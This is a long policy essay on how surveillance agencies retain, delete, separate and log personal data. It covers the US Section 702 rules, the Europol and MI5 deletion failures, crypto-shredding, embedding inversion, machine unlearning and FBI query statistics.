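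## Time limits and deletion

European courts require police either to set a maximum retention period or to review their records regularly, but leave governments to write the rules. Whether a record is deleted on time depends on the wording of those rules and on how the agency's computers work.

An expiry rule has to specify when the retention period starts, how long it lasts, which records are exempt, who may extend the period, and how anyone can check that the agency has deleted the records. The American rules on intercepted messages are a good example because many of these details are public.

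### One email under the American rules

Suppose the NSA collected the email from Detroit to Beirut on 1 June 2025, under a Section 702 certification that expired on 31 March 2026. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) starts the five-year period when the certification expires, so the agency may keep the unread email until 31 March 2031, almost six years after collecting it. These rules date from July 2024, and the intelligence director's office has since released a newer set (ODNI, 2025).

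An analyst may open the email sooner. If she sees that it concerns an American and fails the retention standards, for instance because it contains no foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, the NSA must destroy it "upon recognition". This duty protects people only if somebody reads their messages. The NSA also intercepts some messages in bundles, and it may keep a whole bundle if any message in it meets the standards.

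Four members of the House from both parties proposed a stricter rule in March 2026. Section 104 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would start the period on the day of collection. It distinguishes between two kinds of messages:

- **Evaluated messages** to, from or about a protected person would have to go within five years unless the agency specifically knows that they contain foreign intelligence.
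- **Unevaluated messages** would also have to go within five years, unless the agency can reasonably determine that they do not involve a protected person.

The rule for unevaluated messages is a sensible default, since the agency cannot keep a message just because nobody has checked whether an American wrote it. The bill protects Americans anywhere and anyone believed to be in the United States, so it would cover a foreign student in Detroit.

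| What happens to the email | NSA rules of July 2024 | Section 104 of the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reads it | Deletion by 31 March 2031 | Deletion by 1 June 2030 |
| An analyst reads it in 2027 and finds nothing useful | Deletion in 2027 | Deletion by 1 June 2030 at the latest |
| An analyst finds foreign intelligence in it | The NSA may keep it for longer | The five-year limit does not apply |
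| A court case requires it as evidence | The NSA keeps it until the Justice Department releases it | The agency keeps it until the case no longer requires it |

The last row describes a litigation hold, an order to preserve records that a court case may need. Without holds, an agency could destroy evidence needed by someone suing it over surveillance. The NSA's rules allow holds for "pending or anticipated" cases, but the bill allows them only for pending ones. Both restrict the use of the preserved records. Under the NSA's rules, staff not working on the litigation may open them only case by case, after consulting the Justice Department.

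The bill also makes an exception for information that the government is using in an investigation or proceeding under the rules of Section 702. The attorney general would have to approve the exception in writing, but Section 104 does not require a report to Congress or set a maximum extension. A hostile government with a loyal attorney general could open investigations of its critics and use this exception to keep their messages.

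The bill also does not define "evaluated". Suppose an agency lets AI software evaluate 100 million messages that involve Americans, and the software wrongly finds foreign intelligence in 1 per cent of them. If the software's finding counts as knowing, the agency could keep a million ordinary messages beyond the five-year limit. Congress could close this gap by requiring a person to confirm each finding.

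If Congress passed the bill, the attorney general could delay any provision, including the new limits, for up to a year to build the necessary systems or train staff, according to a summary from Senator Lee's office, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026).

### Encrypted messages and collection without a court order

A different law applies when American agencies intercept messages without a court order, as they often do abroad. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications* set a five-year limit for this material too, but do not say what event starts the period. They let an agency keep a message for longer if:

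- the agency has determined that it is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or helps to understand it
- a law enforcement agency holds it as evidence of a crime
- it is encrypted or seems to have a secret meaning
- nobody in the conversation appears to be American
- the agency needs it to prevent an imminent threat to life
- the agency needs it for technical checks or to comply with a legal duty
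- the head of the agency decides that national security requires it.

The agency head must send the congressional intelligence committees a written explanation that includes the length of the extension, but the law sets no maximum.

The exception for encrypted messages is probably the widest. It resembles an older NSA rule, reproduced by the national security blog emptywheel (2013), that let the agency keep encrypted messages for as long as they were useful for code-breaking. When few people used encryption, an encrypted message was a reasonable sign that somebody had something to hide. Now ordinary people use it every day, often because their phones encrypt messages automatically.

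Intelligence agencies have reason to keep encrypted messages, because they may later find a key or build a computer that can break the code. But this also makes the exception dangerous, because a government in 2045 might read a private conversation from 2025 that no official could read at the time. Section 406 of the bill would apply the five-year limit to foreign intelligence collected outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, expressly including encrypted messages.

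The looser law could become more important if Section 702 is not renewed. In June 2026, senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the government to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. If agencies used such an order to collect messages to or from Americans without a court's approval, the looser law, with its seven exceptions, would generally apply to those messages.

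### Europol's unsorted data

National police forces send Europol, the EU's police agency, large datasets such as the contents of seized phones. These include data on many people with no connection to a crime. Europol's rules let it keep data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims, so it had to sort each dataset to find out whose data it could keep.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that oversees EU bodies, opened an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and formally reprimanded it in 2020. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered the agency to sort new datasets within six months and erase whatever it had not sorted by then. It gave Europol a year to deal with older data. The Guardian reported that the agency held at least four petabytes of data, including information on at least 250,000 current or former suspects and many people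 who had been in contact with them.

Europol objected that its work and the investigations it supported often took longer than six months. EU lawmakers were already negotiating a new Europol law, which took effect on 28 June 2022, about six months before Europol's deadline for the older data. It gave the agency 18 months to sort new data, and up to three years in justified cases. It also let national authorities and other suppliers approve the continued use of datasets they had sent before the law took effect, so Europol could lawfully keep data that its supervisor had ordered it to erase.

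The supervisor sued the European Parliament and the Council in September 2022, arguing that the two provisions on old data undermined its independence. The EU's General Court dismissed the case a year later, finding that the supervisor was not entitled to bring it, and did not decide whether the provisions were lawful. The supervisor appealed.

The Europol case shows that a retention limit can fail even with a capable regulator and a clear deadline. Lawmakers changed the rule before the deadline arrived, for the understandable reason that national police did not want to lose evidence. No hostile government was involved. A limit is more likely to survive if the agency deletes records continuously and never builds up a backlog that seems too valuable to lose.

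On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed another expansion of Europol's powers. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) says Europol could collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether the data were relevant. It could also join EU-funded research projects on new policing technology. The Commission wants Europol to lead the EU in AI-driven policing and says the changes would spare national police much manual data handling. Human rights groups oppose the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech-backed expansion of Europol policing agency* (2026).

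Former Europol officials also told journalists in May 2026 that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main network, and that data protection requirements did not apply to these systems in practice. Statewatch reports that the legal campaign group Front-LEX has asked the supervisor to ban them. If the officials are right, an inspector who checked only the main network could find that Europol had deleted everything there on time and miss a copy held in another system.

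### MI5's failure to delete

The law required MI5, Britain's domestic security service, to delete intercepted material once it no longer had a good reason to keep it. Ministers approved MI5's warrants on the understanding that it did so. But MI5 had copied some of the material into computer systems where it could not be sure what was stored, who had access to it or whether anyone deleted it.

In early 2019, MI5 reported the failures to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees its surveillance. The home secretary told Parliament about them that May. In January 2023, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the intelligence services, ruled that MI5 had held some material unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019. It also found that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. The tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order MI5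 to destroy the material.

MI5 held this material for years without anyone having to break the deletion rule deliberately, because managers did not know where all the copies were. An agency therefore needs an inventory of its systems before it can promise to delete anything, and it should not load records into a new system that cannot delete them.

### What remains after deletion

Deleting a record from a database usually leaves copies in its backups. If the agency keeps backups for a year, a five-year limit is in effect a six-year limit. Restoring an old backup can also bring deleted records back, so the agency needs to keep a list of deleted record numbers and delete those records again after each restoration. The list should contain only numbers, since a list of names would itself be a small archive.

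Time limits are harder to enforce on copies sent to other agencies. The FBI kept the results of the CIA's mail-opening programme in its own files, so they would have survived even if the CIA had deleted its copies. One remedy is to attach the original expiry date to every copy and require the recipient to delete it by then, with penalties for non-compliance.

It is also unclear whether the retention limits apply to summaries. Sections 104 and 406 of the U.S. House of Representatives' bill do not mention derived data, although the bill's section on purchased datasets does. The retention clauses cover "any information" about a protected person, so a court could decide that this includes a summary or an embedding. But a government lawyer could argue that Congress deliberately left derived data out of these clauses, since it mentioned such data elsewhere in the bill. It would be better for the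 bill to say explicitly that anything computed from a message must be deleted when the message is.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn embeddings back into words. The model guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the real one and corrects the guess. By repeating this many times, it recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. In a test on clinical notes, it recovered 89 per cent of patients' full names.

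An embedding has more than enough room to hold the words of a short text. A typical embedding of 1,536 numbers takes up about 6,000 bytes, while a text of 32 tokens takes up about 130. Longer passages are much harder to recover exactly, but an official may not need the exact words. The embedding can still show that a deleted message was close in meaning to a question such as "who criticised the mayor?"

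### Models trained on expired records

An agency may also train a model on its archive, for example to recognise local slang or spot suspicious messages. Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia may use unanonymised data for AI training if anonymising it would take disproportionate effort. The state's data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, warned in heise online's *AI training for police & Co* that the volume of police data could easily justify this exception. She added that the police do not always meet their deletion deadlines, and that their files include witnesses, lawyers and people who called the emergency number.

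The American rules may leave a similar gap. The NSA's 2024 rules do not restrict "activities necessary to create, test, or conduct technical maintenance" of systems that handle Section 702 messages. A lawyer could argue that this exception covers training a search model on raw messages, although the rules also require staff to keep any departure from them as narrow as practicable.

A model can memorise some of the text it is trained on. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200 (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). Deleting the original messages from an archive does not remove passages that a model has already memorised.

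Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model without starting again. Tests of language models in 2024 found that it often hid information without removing it:

- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy on the other facts, which they could not have worked out from the retraining.
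- Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, stored the numbers inside unlearned models less precisely, a common way to save memory. The share of the supposedly forgotten knowledge that the models retained rose from 21 to 83 per cent on average, for methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities.

Newer methods may work better, but an agency that relies on one should have to show that outsiders could not use tests like these to recover the information.

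The surest method is to retrain the model without the deleted records. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) made this cheaper in *Machine Unlearning* by splitting the training data into groups and training a separate model on each. Deleting one record then requires retraining only one of the models. With 20 groups and *k* randomly chosen deletions, the expected share of models that need retraining is:

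1 − (1 − 1/20)^*k*

For 50 deletions this is already 92 per cent, so random groups help little when thousands of records expire every day. An agency could instead group the records by month of collection. A five-year archive would have 60 models, and each month the agency would delete the oldest model together with the records it was trained on. The models might be less accurate because each would be trained on less data, but the agency would not need unlearning to remove expired records.

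### Deletion by destroying keys

Finding and overwriting every copy of an old record is difficult. An agency can avoid much of this work by encrypting its records from the start and later destroying the key. Engineers call this crypto-shredding, and it works like this:

1. Every day, a tamper-resistant device creates a new random key of 256 bits.
2. The system encrypts everything that arrives that day with this key before saving it, including index entries and embeddings.
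3. When an authorised official opens a record, the device decrypts it without revealing the key.
4. Shortly before the records expire, staff move any exempt ones to a separate store with a different key.
5. The device erases the day's key, and every encrypted copy of the remaining records becomes unreadable, even on a forgotten backup tape.

All the keys for a five-year archive would take up only about 58 kilobytes. Guessing one is hopeless, because there are about 10^77 possibilities.

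Destroying an encryption key does not delete data if somebody has copied the key or saved a decrypted record elsewhere, or if the agency stored the data before it started encrypting. A single key for the whole archive would be useless for routine expiry, since destroying it would delete everything. Destroying a daily key would delete everyone's records from that day, so it cannot be used to remove only one person's. AI retrieval works fastest with embeddings that are already decrypted, so engineers will be tempted to keep a readable index permanently in memory, where it would remain usable after the key is destroyed.

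Quantum computers probably do not threaten a good 256-bit key directly, but they could break some of the older methods that organisations use to send keys to each other. An enemy who recorded such a transfer might eventually recover the key.

A hostile government could still order the agency to stop destroying keys. A partial solution is to split each key in two and have a court hold one half and destroy it on schedule. The agency would then need the court's cooperation to read new records, and could not extend the retention period alone. Officials could still copy records, but only before the court destroyed its half, and such a large export would be easier to notice.

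### Checking that an agency has deleted its records

Deletion is hard to prove because outsiders can't tell a deleted record from a well-hidden one. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of American call records after finding that phone companies had sent it some data it was not entitled to receive. This was good evidence that an intelligence agency can give up a huge collection, but the public had to trust the agency that no copies remained.

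Inspectors can better test whether an agency deletes its records by planting artificial ones in the archive and searching for them after they should have expired. If the agency fails to delete a share *f* of its records, the chance of finding at least one of *n* planted records is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 300 planted records, inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of discovering a failure that affects 1 per cent of the archive. They should also search the backups and embeddings, and the agency must not know which records are artificial. The test cannot reveal a copy on a computer the inspectors do not know about.

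### The agencies' case for long retention

Intelligence agencies argue that a message's importance often becomes clear only years later, especially when they are looking for foreign spies. Some of the ten Russian agents whom the FBI arrested in 2010 had lived in the United States for more than a decade.

This argument is strong for people who are already under investigation, but most retention rules contain an exception for them. The FBI had been watching several of the Russian agents for years, so it would not have needed an archive of everyone else's messages to keep its evidence against them. Cases are harder when nobody suspected the person until after the records had expired.

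An agency's loss in those cases depends on how long it takes to recognise that a message matters. If that delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of *m* years, an agency that keeps messages for *R* years will still have a share 1 − e^(−*R*/*m*) of the important ones when it recognises them.

| Average delay | One-year limit | Five-year limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 63% | 99% |
| Three years | 28% | 81% |
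| Ten years | 10% | 39% |

If the average delay is one year, extending the period beyond five years achieves almost nothing. If it is ten years, even a five-year limit loses most of the important messages. Agencies could measure the delay by recording how old each message is when it first contributes to an intelligence report, but they do not seem to publish such figures. The European figures on police requests come from ordinary investigations and may not apply to spies, so lawmakers should ask intelligence agencies for their own figures before accepting a long retention period.

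AI makes old messages more useful but also weakens the claim that agencies need years to sort what they collect. Europol has 18 months to sort a dataset, which would be generous for a system that can read it in a few days.

Having AI evaluate everything immediately would allow a shorter retention period, but it would also expose more messages to review. At present, the Detroit woman's email may expire before anyone reads it. With automatic evaluation, software would read every American's message on arrival, and the agency would choose which ones to keep based on the software's judgments, including mistaken ones.

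## Minimization: keeping less and keeping databases apart

Deletion removes records after some years, while minimization aims to keep information about bystanders out of the archive from the start, or at least away from most officials. American surveillance law has required minimization since 1978.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the attorney general to adopt minimization procedures. As far as the government's need for foreign intelligence allows, these procedures must limit how much non-public information about Americans an agency acquires and keeps, and prohibit sharing it. An agency may still name an American in a report if readers need the name to understand the intelligence, and it may keep and pass on evidence of a crime. The Act protects citizens, permanent residents and most US companies, but not foreigners abroad.

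A lot depends on what counts as a need. Foreign intelligence includes information necessary to conduct foreign affairs, so an American's gossip about a Lebanese minister could qualify.

Minimization also tends to happen late. Police who tap a phone in a drugs case should stop listening when the suspect's mother rings about dinner, but intelligence agencies generally record everything and minimize afterwards. This leaves them with a large store of raw, or unminimized, messages.

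### Masking the woman in Detroit

The name of the woman who wrote to Beirut stays in the stored copy of her email. Trained analysts can see it there, and officials can search for it, as CyberScoop reports. The NSA also passes some raw messages to the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which follow their own minimization procedures.

An analyst normally removes her name only when writing a report for the rest of the government. If she told her cousin that her employer was selling generators to a Lebanese ministry, the report would attribute this to "a U.S. person". This is called masking. A diplomat who reads the report can ask the NSA for the name but has to explain why he needs it. If the email contained evidence of a crime, the NSA could give it to the FBI with her name included.

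Unmasking became a political dispute after the 2016 election, when Republicans accused Obama administration officials of using it against Donald Trump's associates. Because the requests had left records, a federal prosecutor appointed by Attorney General William Barr was able to examine them. He ended his review in 2020 without bringing charges.

Masking protects the woman from people who read reports, but not from anyone who can search the raw store. AI also makes it easier to guess who a masked person is. If the report mentions a chemistry teacher in Detroit who visited Beirut in May, a model with access to school staff lists and flight records might identify the teacher in a few seconds. Analysts could write vaguer descriptions, and the rules could treat an AI search that identifies a masked person as an unmasking request.

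The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must approve the procedures for Section 702, so a new attorney general cannot rewrite them alone, as several did with the FBI's domestic guidelines. But the court relies heavily on the government to report violations.

### Three harmless tables

Separation is a different way of keeping less in one place. Each database holds too little to describe anyone's life, and the law or the technology prevents officials from combining them. The imaginary town of Elena Marsh, the teacher, might have these three:

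| Database | Contents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle register | Number plate, owner | KV 418, Elena Marsh |
| Parking payments | Number plate, street, time | KV 418, Mill Street, first Monday of each month, 7–9 p.m. |
| Hall bookings | Street, time, organisation | Mill Street, first Monday of each month, 7–9 p.m., an opposition party |

The number plate connects the first table to the second, and the street and time connect the second to the third. Together the tables suggest that Marsh goes to opposition meetings, although none of them records anyone's politics. Another driver, who pays for an hour of parking every Friday when a Muslim congregation rents the hall, has probably revealed his religion.

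A single evening would prove little. Suppose the town has 50,000 drivers and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of parking near the hall on a given Monday for some other reason. About 100 such drivers would be there during one meeting. If their visits were independent, the expected number present at both of two particular meetings would be only 0.2. But real visits are not independent. Somebody may have a regular swimming lesson next door, and the software could easily list that person as a party member.

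Deletion and separation can support each other here. If the town deleted parking payments after three weeks, it would never have more than one monthly meeting on file, so Marsh would be hard to tell from the other 100 drivers. Three weeks of payments would still show a pattern of weekly prayers.

In a well-known American case, linking just two tables was enough to identify a patient whose name had been removed. In the 1990s, Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll of the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to find the records of the governor, William Weld. Six people in Cambridge had his date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his postcode.

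### What technical separation would have to prevent

Separate databases can still be linked if they share an identifier, such as a number plate or a Social Security number. Austria tries to avoid this by giving each person a different identifier for each area of government. Software calculates each identifier from a secret base number with a one-way function, so a tax official cannot turn a tax identifier into a health identifier without the help of a central authority.

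But Sweeney matched records without a shared identifier. In a district of 5,000 people whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, and the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is about e^(−5,000/58,400), or 92 per cent. So the separate databases would also have to store only the year of birth where that is enough. Free text is harder to protect, as the matching of forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles showed.

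An AI agent can also join databases without anyone merging them. If it has a login for each of the town's three systems, it can look up the hall booking, search the parking payments and then check the plate, keeping the results in its working memory. For the person concerned, this is as bad as a merged database. Separation therefore has to limit what one user or program can query across all the systems, as well as where the data are stored. The CJEU's demand for "watertight separation" of retained IP addresses would give little protection if one agent could query both sides.

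One option is to let officials ask only narrow yes-or-no questions, such as "does this plate belong to this person?" This fails without a cap on the number of questions. At ten questions a second, a program could check all 50,000 drivers in 83 minutes, while a limit of 100 a day would stretch that to 500 days.

Separating databases can keep investigators from information they need. The inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 criticised barriers that had stopped American intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing what they knew. German police missed the connections between the NSU's murders for years. These failures are a much stronger argument for sharing information about particular suspects, which a narrow query can often do, than for giving many officials open access to everyone's records.

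### The American order against "information silos"

The United States has recently moved towards joining its databases. *Executive Order 14243* (Trump, 2025), issued on 20 March 2025, directed agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems to look for waste, fraud and abuse. The order expressly includes consolidating records from different agencies. It gave agencies 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered this, as far as the law allowed.

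Another clause requires "unfettered access" to comprehensive data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data in third-party databases. It does not mention fraud or any other purpose. The order sets no retention period for the combined records and does not require agencies to log who searches them. Its definition of an agency excludes the president's executive office.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) presents the order as a way to save public money. That is a serious reason, since GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. But many fraud checks need only a narrow comparison, such as whether a pension recipient is on a list of people who have died. Congress regulated such comparisons in 1988, requiring written agreements between agencies, deadlines for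 destroying the matched records and, in general, independent verification before an agency cuts off a benefit.

### Social Security records and voters

Officials originally used the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system to check, one person at a time, whether someone born abroad qualified for certain benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security made bulk searches possible, linked the system to Social Security data and added citizens born in the United States, according to Joffe-Block's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026). By April 2026, officials had run more than 60 million voter records through it and flagged 21,000 people as potential noncitizens.

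That is about one voter in 2,900. When so few voters are flagged, even rare errors could account for a large share of them. If the system wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, about 6,000 of the 21,000 would be citizens. Joffe-Block describes one citizen who was flagged, Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents did. Texas flagged him and more than 2,700 others. He missed the deadline to prove his citizenship and lost his registration. He regained it after renewing his passport.

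In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that the overhaul was unlawful. She found that it broke the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and that the agencies had used citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. According to *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026), she held that Congress had expressly prohibited this kind of centralisation. The department's general counsel replied that the left was fighting to stop the government "from solving problems they insist do not exist".

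An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, one of the plaintiffs announced on 5 September (EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*). The Supreme Court then sided 6–3 with the government, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). Its order of 25 September temporarily lifted the restrictions, less than six weeks before the midterm elections (PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026)).

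A retention limit could have done little for Nel, because the government needs Social Security records for as long as a person works or draws a pension. The main protection for these records has to come from limits on joining them with other databases and reusing them. His case also shows that merging databases can spread old mistakes. An outdated citizenship entry may do no harm in a pension file but could keep someone from voting after a merger.

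### Tax addresses for immigration officers

After Watergate, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing tax information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025, under an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the IRS began processing requests for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. It accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if the number was not a real ZIP code, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026). The IRS had sent ICE 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped it.

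That judge found that the IRS had dropped its policy of strict confidentiality without acknowledging or explaining the change (*CTR v IRS Opinion*, 2025). In February 2026, the government won a similar case before the federal appeals court in Washington. The court held that the law probably lets the IRS disclose an address when the proper official submits a complete request (Congressional Research Service, *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*). The same month, a court in Massachusetts temporarily blocked the sharing (Bloomberg Government, *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*, 2026).

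On 8 September, a different panel of the Washington appeals court upheld the original block. The two appeal rulings can be reconciled because the law may allow ICE to get an address, but only through a proper request for each person. The IRS had instead used a procedure that "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

The government called the flawed disclosures an "inadvertent misapplication" of its policy and objected that the judge had created a "pre-clearance regime" for future requests, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. It also argued that the block hindered law enforcement, which the court said was a complaint for Congress. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) also quotes the judges as warning that unlawful disclosures would probably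 be difficult or impossible to remedy. A court can block future transfers, but if ICE has already used an address to find someone, an order to delete the record comes too late.

### Buying the data instead

An agency can avoid many limits on collection by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to data it bought. Privacy groups call this the data broker loophole, and EPIC urges Congress to close it in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*.

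Brokers often sell location data under a device number instead of a name, but a phone's overnight location usually identifies its owner. In 2021 a senior official of the American Catholic bishops' conference resigned after a newsletter used commercial app data, which it could get without police powers or a warrant, to link a phone to his home, his office and gay bars.

The FBI can arrest people, which is a reason to restrict its purchases of data on Americans' movements even if advertisers can buy the same data. Defenders of the purchases reasonably ask why the FBI should be unable to buy what advertisers and foreign spies can, but if foreign spies are buying this data, that is a reason to restrict the sellers too.

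The House of Representatives passed a ban in 2024, but the Senate did not. According to the summary from Senator Lee's office, Title II of the Government Surveillance Reform Act would now forbid federal law enforcement agencies to buy personal data about Americans or people in the United States. It makes these main exceptions:

- An agency may buy a larger dataset if it cannot reasonably exclude the protected people, but must then minimize their data.
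- It may buy data that come only from lawful public sources, except biometric data, if every company in the chain of sale swears that it obtained them legally.
- It may obtain data for background checks with the person's consent.

Agencies could avoid much of the ban if they interpreted the exception for larger datasets broadly. They should rarely need the exception for location data, since a broker can filter out phones that are in the United States. State and local police could keep buying data, but many would have to report each year how much they spent and roughly how many people the data covered.

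A separate part of the bill would require intelligence agencies to get a warrant or similar court order, with exceptions, before opening Americans' most sensitive information in material collected outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The bill would also extend Section 702 until April 2030, a concession to supporters of the surveillance programme. In November, the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

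### A report on AI and raw intelligence

The public does not know which AI systems can read the raw messages that agencies collect under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In April, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026), which would give the attorney general and the director of national intelligence 120 days to report on every use of AI with access to this unminimized information.

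For each system, they would have to state what it does, who developed it, how the agency tested it, what data it was trained on, when it first got access, whether the surveillance court had ruled on it, and which other data sources it uses. The last item is especially useful because it would show whether an agency was joining intercepted messages to purchased or administrative records. The report would go to the intelligence and judiciary committees and to the presiding judges of the two surveillance courts, and the government would have to publish an unclassified version.

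Before giving any future AI system access, the two officials would have to send the same recipients a description and an assessment of whether the use is legal. They would not have to wait for an answer, get the court's approval, or publish these notices. It is unclear whether a new version of an approved model would count as a future system. The bill does not cover data that agencies buy or intercept outside the Act.

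S. 4402 would therefore not prevent any search. It is still a sensible bill, because lawmakers can hardly write minimization rules for AI without knowing what the agencies already use.

### Measuring surveillance as a whole

Parliaments usually consider surveillance powers one at a time, and each can look modest. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court wrote that keeping everyone's communications metadata left less room for other collection without specific grounds. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel built on this to call for an account of all surveillance powers (*Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*).

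The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg has designed a "surveillance barometer" to produce such an account. Kilchling and Ellebrecht, in *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer*, describe how researchers identified about 3,500 provisions and sub-provisions that let German authorities collect personal data. They gave each power a severity score *S* and a score *M* for its safeguards, both on a scale up to 10, and combined them into an intensity:

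intensity = *S* − *S* × 0.15 × *M*/10

Safeguards can therefore reduce the severity by at most 15 per cent. The institute plans to multiply the intensity by a score from 1 to 10 for how often the authorities use the power. For example, a secret computer search that scored 7 for intensity and 1 for frequency would total 7, while a routine bank data query that scored 4 and 10 would total 40. The institute could then combine the totals into an index for a state, a type of agency or the whole country.

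The barometer would make it much harder to add powers without anyone noticing their combined effect, but its weights do not suit old archives. A duty to erase data after use makes up 7.5 per cent of the safeguards score, so moving from the worst possible deletion rule to the best lowers a power's intensity by only about 1 per cent. The index also counts how often authorities use their powers but not how many records they still hold. An estimate of how many records they hold, how old those records are and how many people they cover would be a valuable addition.

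Adding up the scores of separate databases also fails to measure what they show when combined. The town's vehicle register, parking payments and hall bookings would each get a low score, and the total would be low too, even though together they reveal who supports the opposition.

For now, the institute can calculate only the intensity of the powers, using the law as it stood in 2022. It cannot calculate the rest because most German authorities don't supply figures on how often they use their powers. Some still count cases by leafing through paper files. Others have computer systems that could count them automatically but have switched that function off, partly to prevent managers from using it to monitor staff.

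## Access logs: recording who searched for whom

Most German authorities cannot say how often they use their surveillance powers. An access log, which records each search and the reason for it, would provide those figures. But it protects people only if someone reads it and can act on what they find.

### What an entry should contain

Suppose an officer in the imaginary town looks up the teacher Elena Marsh late one evening. A useful log entry would have five fields:

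| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher | Officer 4471, using his own card | Whether he had permission |
| Time | 12 March 2027, 10:14 p.m. | Whether he was on duty |
| Terms | "E. Marsh", "Elena Marsh" | Whom he was looking for |
| Reason | Case 318, burglary in Mill Street | Whether she has anything to do with the case |
| Records opened | Informer's report of 2019, phone log of 2023 | Whether they bear on a burglary |

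The last two fields expose him, because neither record concerns a burglary. If the town logged only his search terms and the case number, the entry would look normal.

Knowing which records people opened also helps when deletion fails. A coding error in a 2020 software update stopped an FBI system from deleting some old emails and chats, so about 72.4 million items stayed past their deadline, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The FBI later reported that its staff had opened 130,514 of these items after the deadline and passed on information from them 193 times. It presumably needed access records to work this out.

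The officer's boss should read the log, but the boss may have ordered the search, so someone outside the chain of command has to read it too. At the FBI, this is mainly the job of lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that these lawyers receive the FBI's logs every week but cannot enter its search systems, so they depend on the FBI to record everything. The public sees much less. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, had to sue for records of improper FBI searches and received them with parts blacked out.

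### How the FBI's count fell

In 2022, the FBI first published how many times it had searched the Section 702 archive for Americans. It had made up to 3.4 million of these searches in 2021, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The FBI later changed its counting method to remove duplicates, so the figures now approximate the number of Americans it searched for. The table uses the newer method, and each year runs from December to November.

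| Year | Searches for Americans |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The new counting method explains little of the fall. Under the old method, searches fell by about 94 per cent from 2021 to 2022, to about 200,000. Under the new one, they fell by about 96 per cent.

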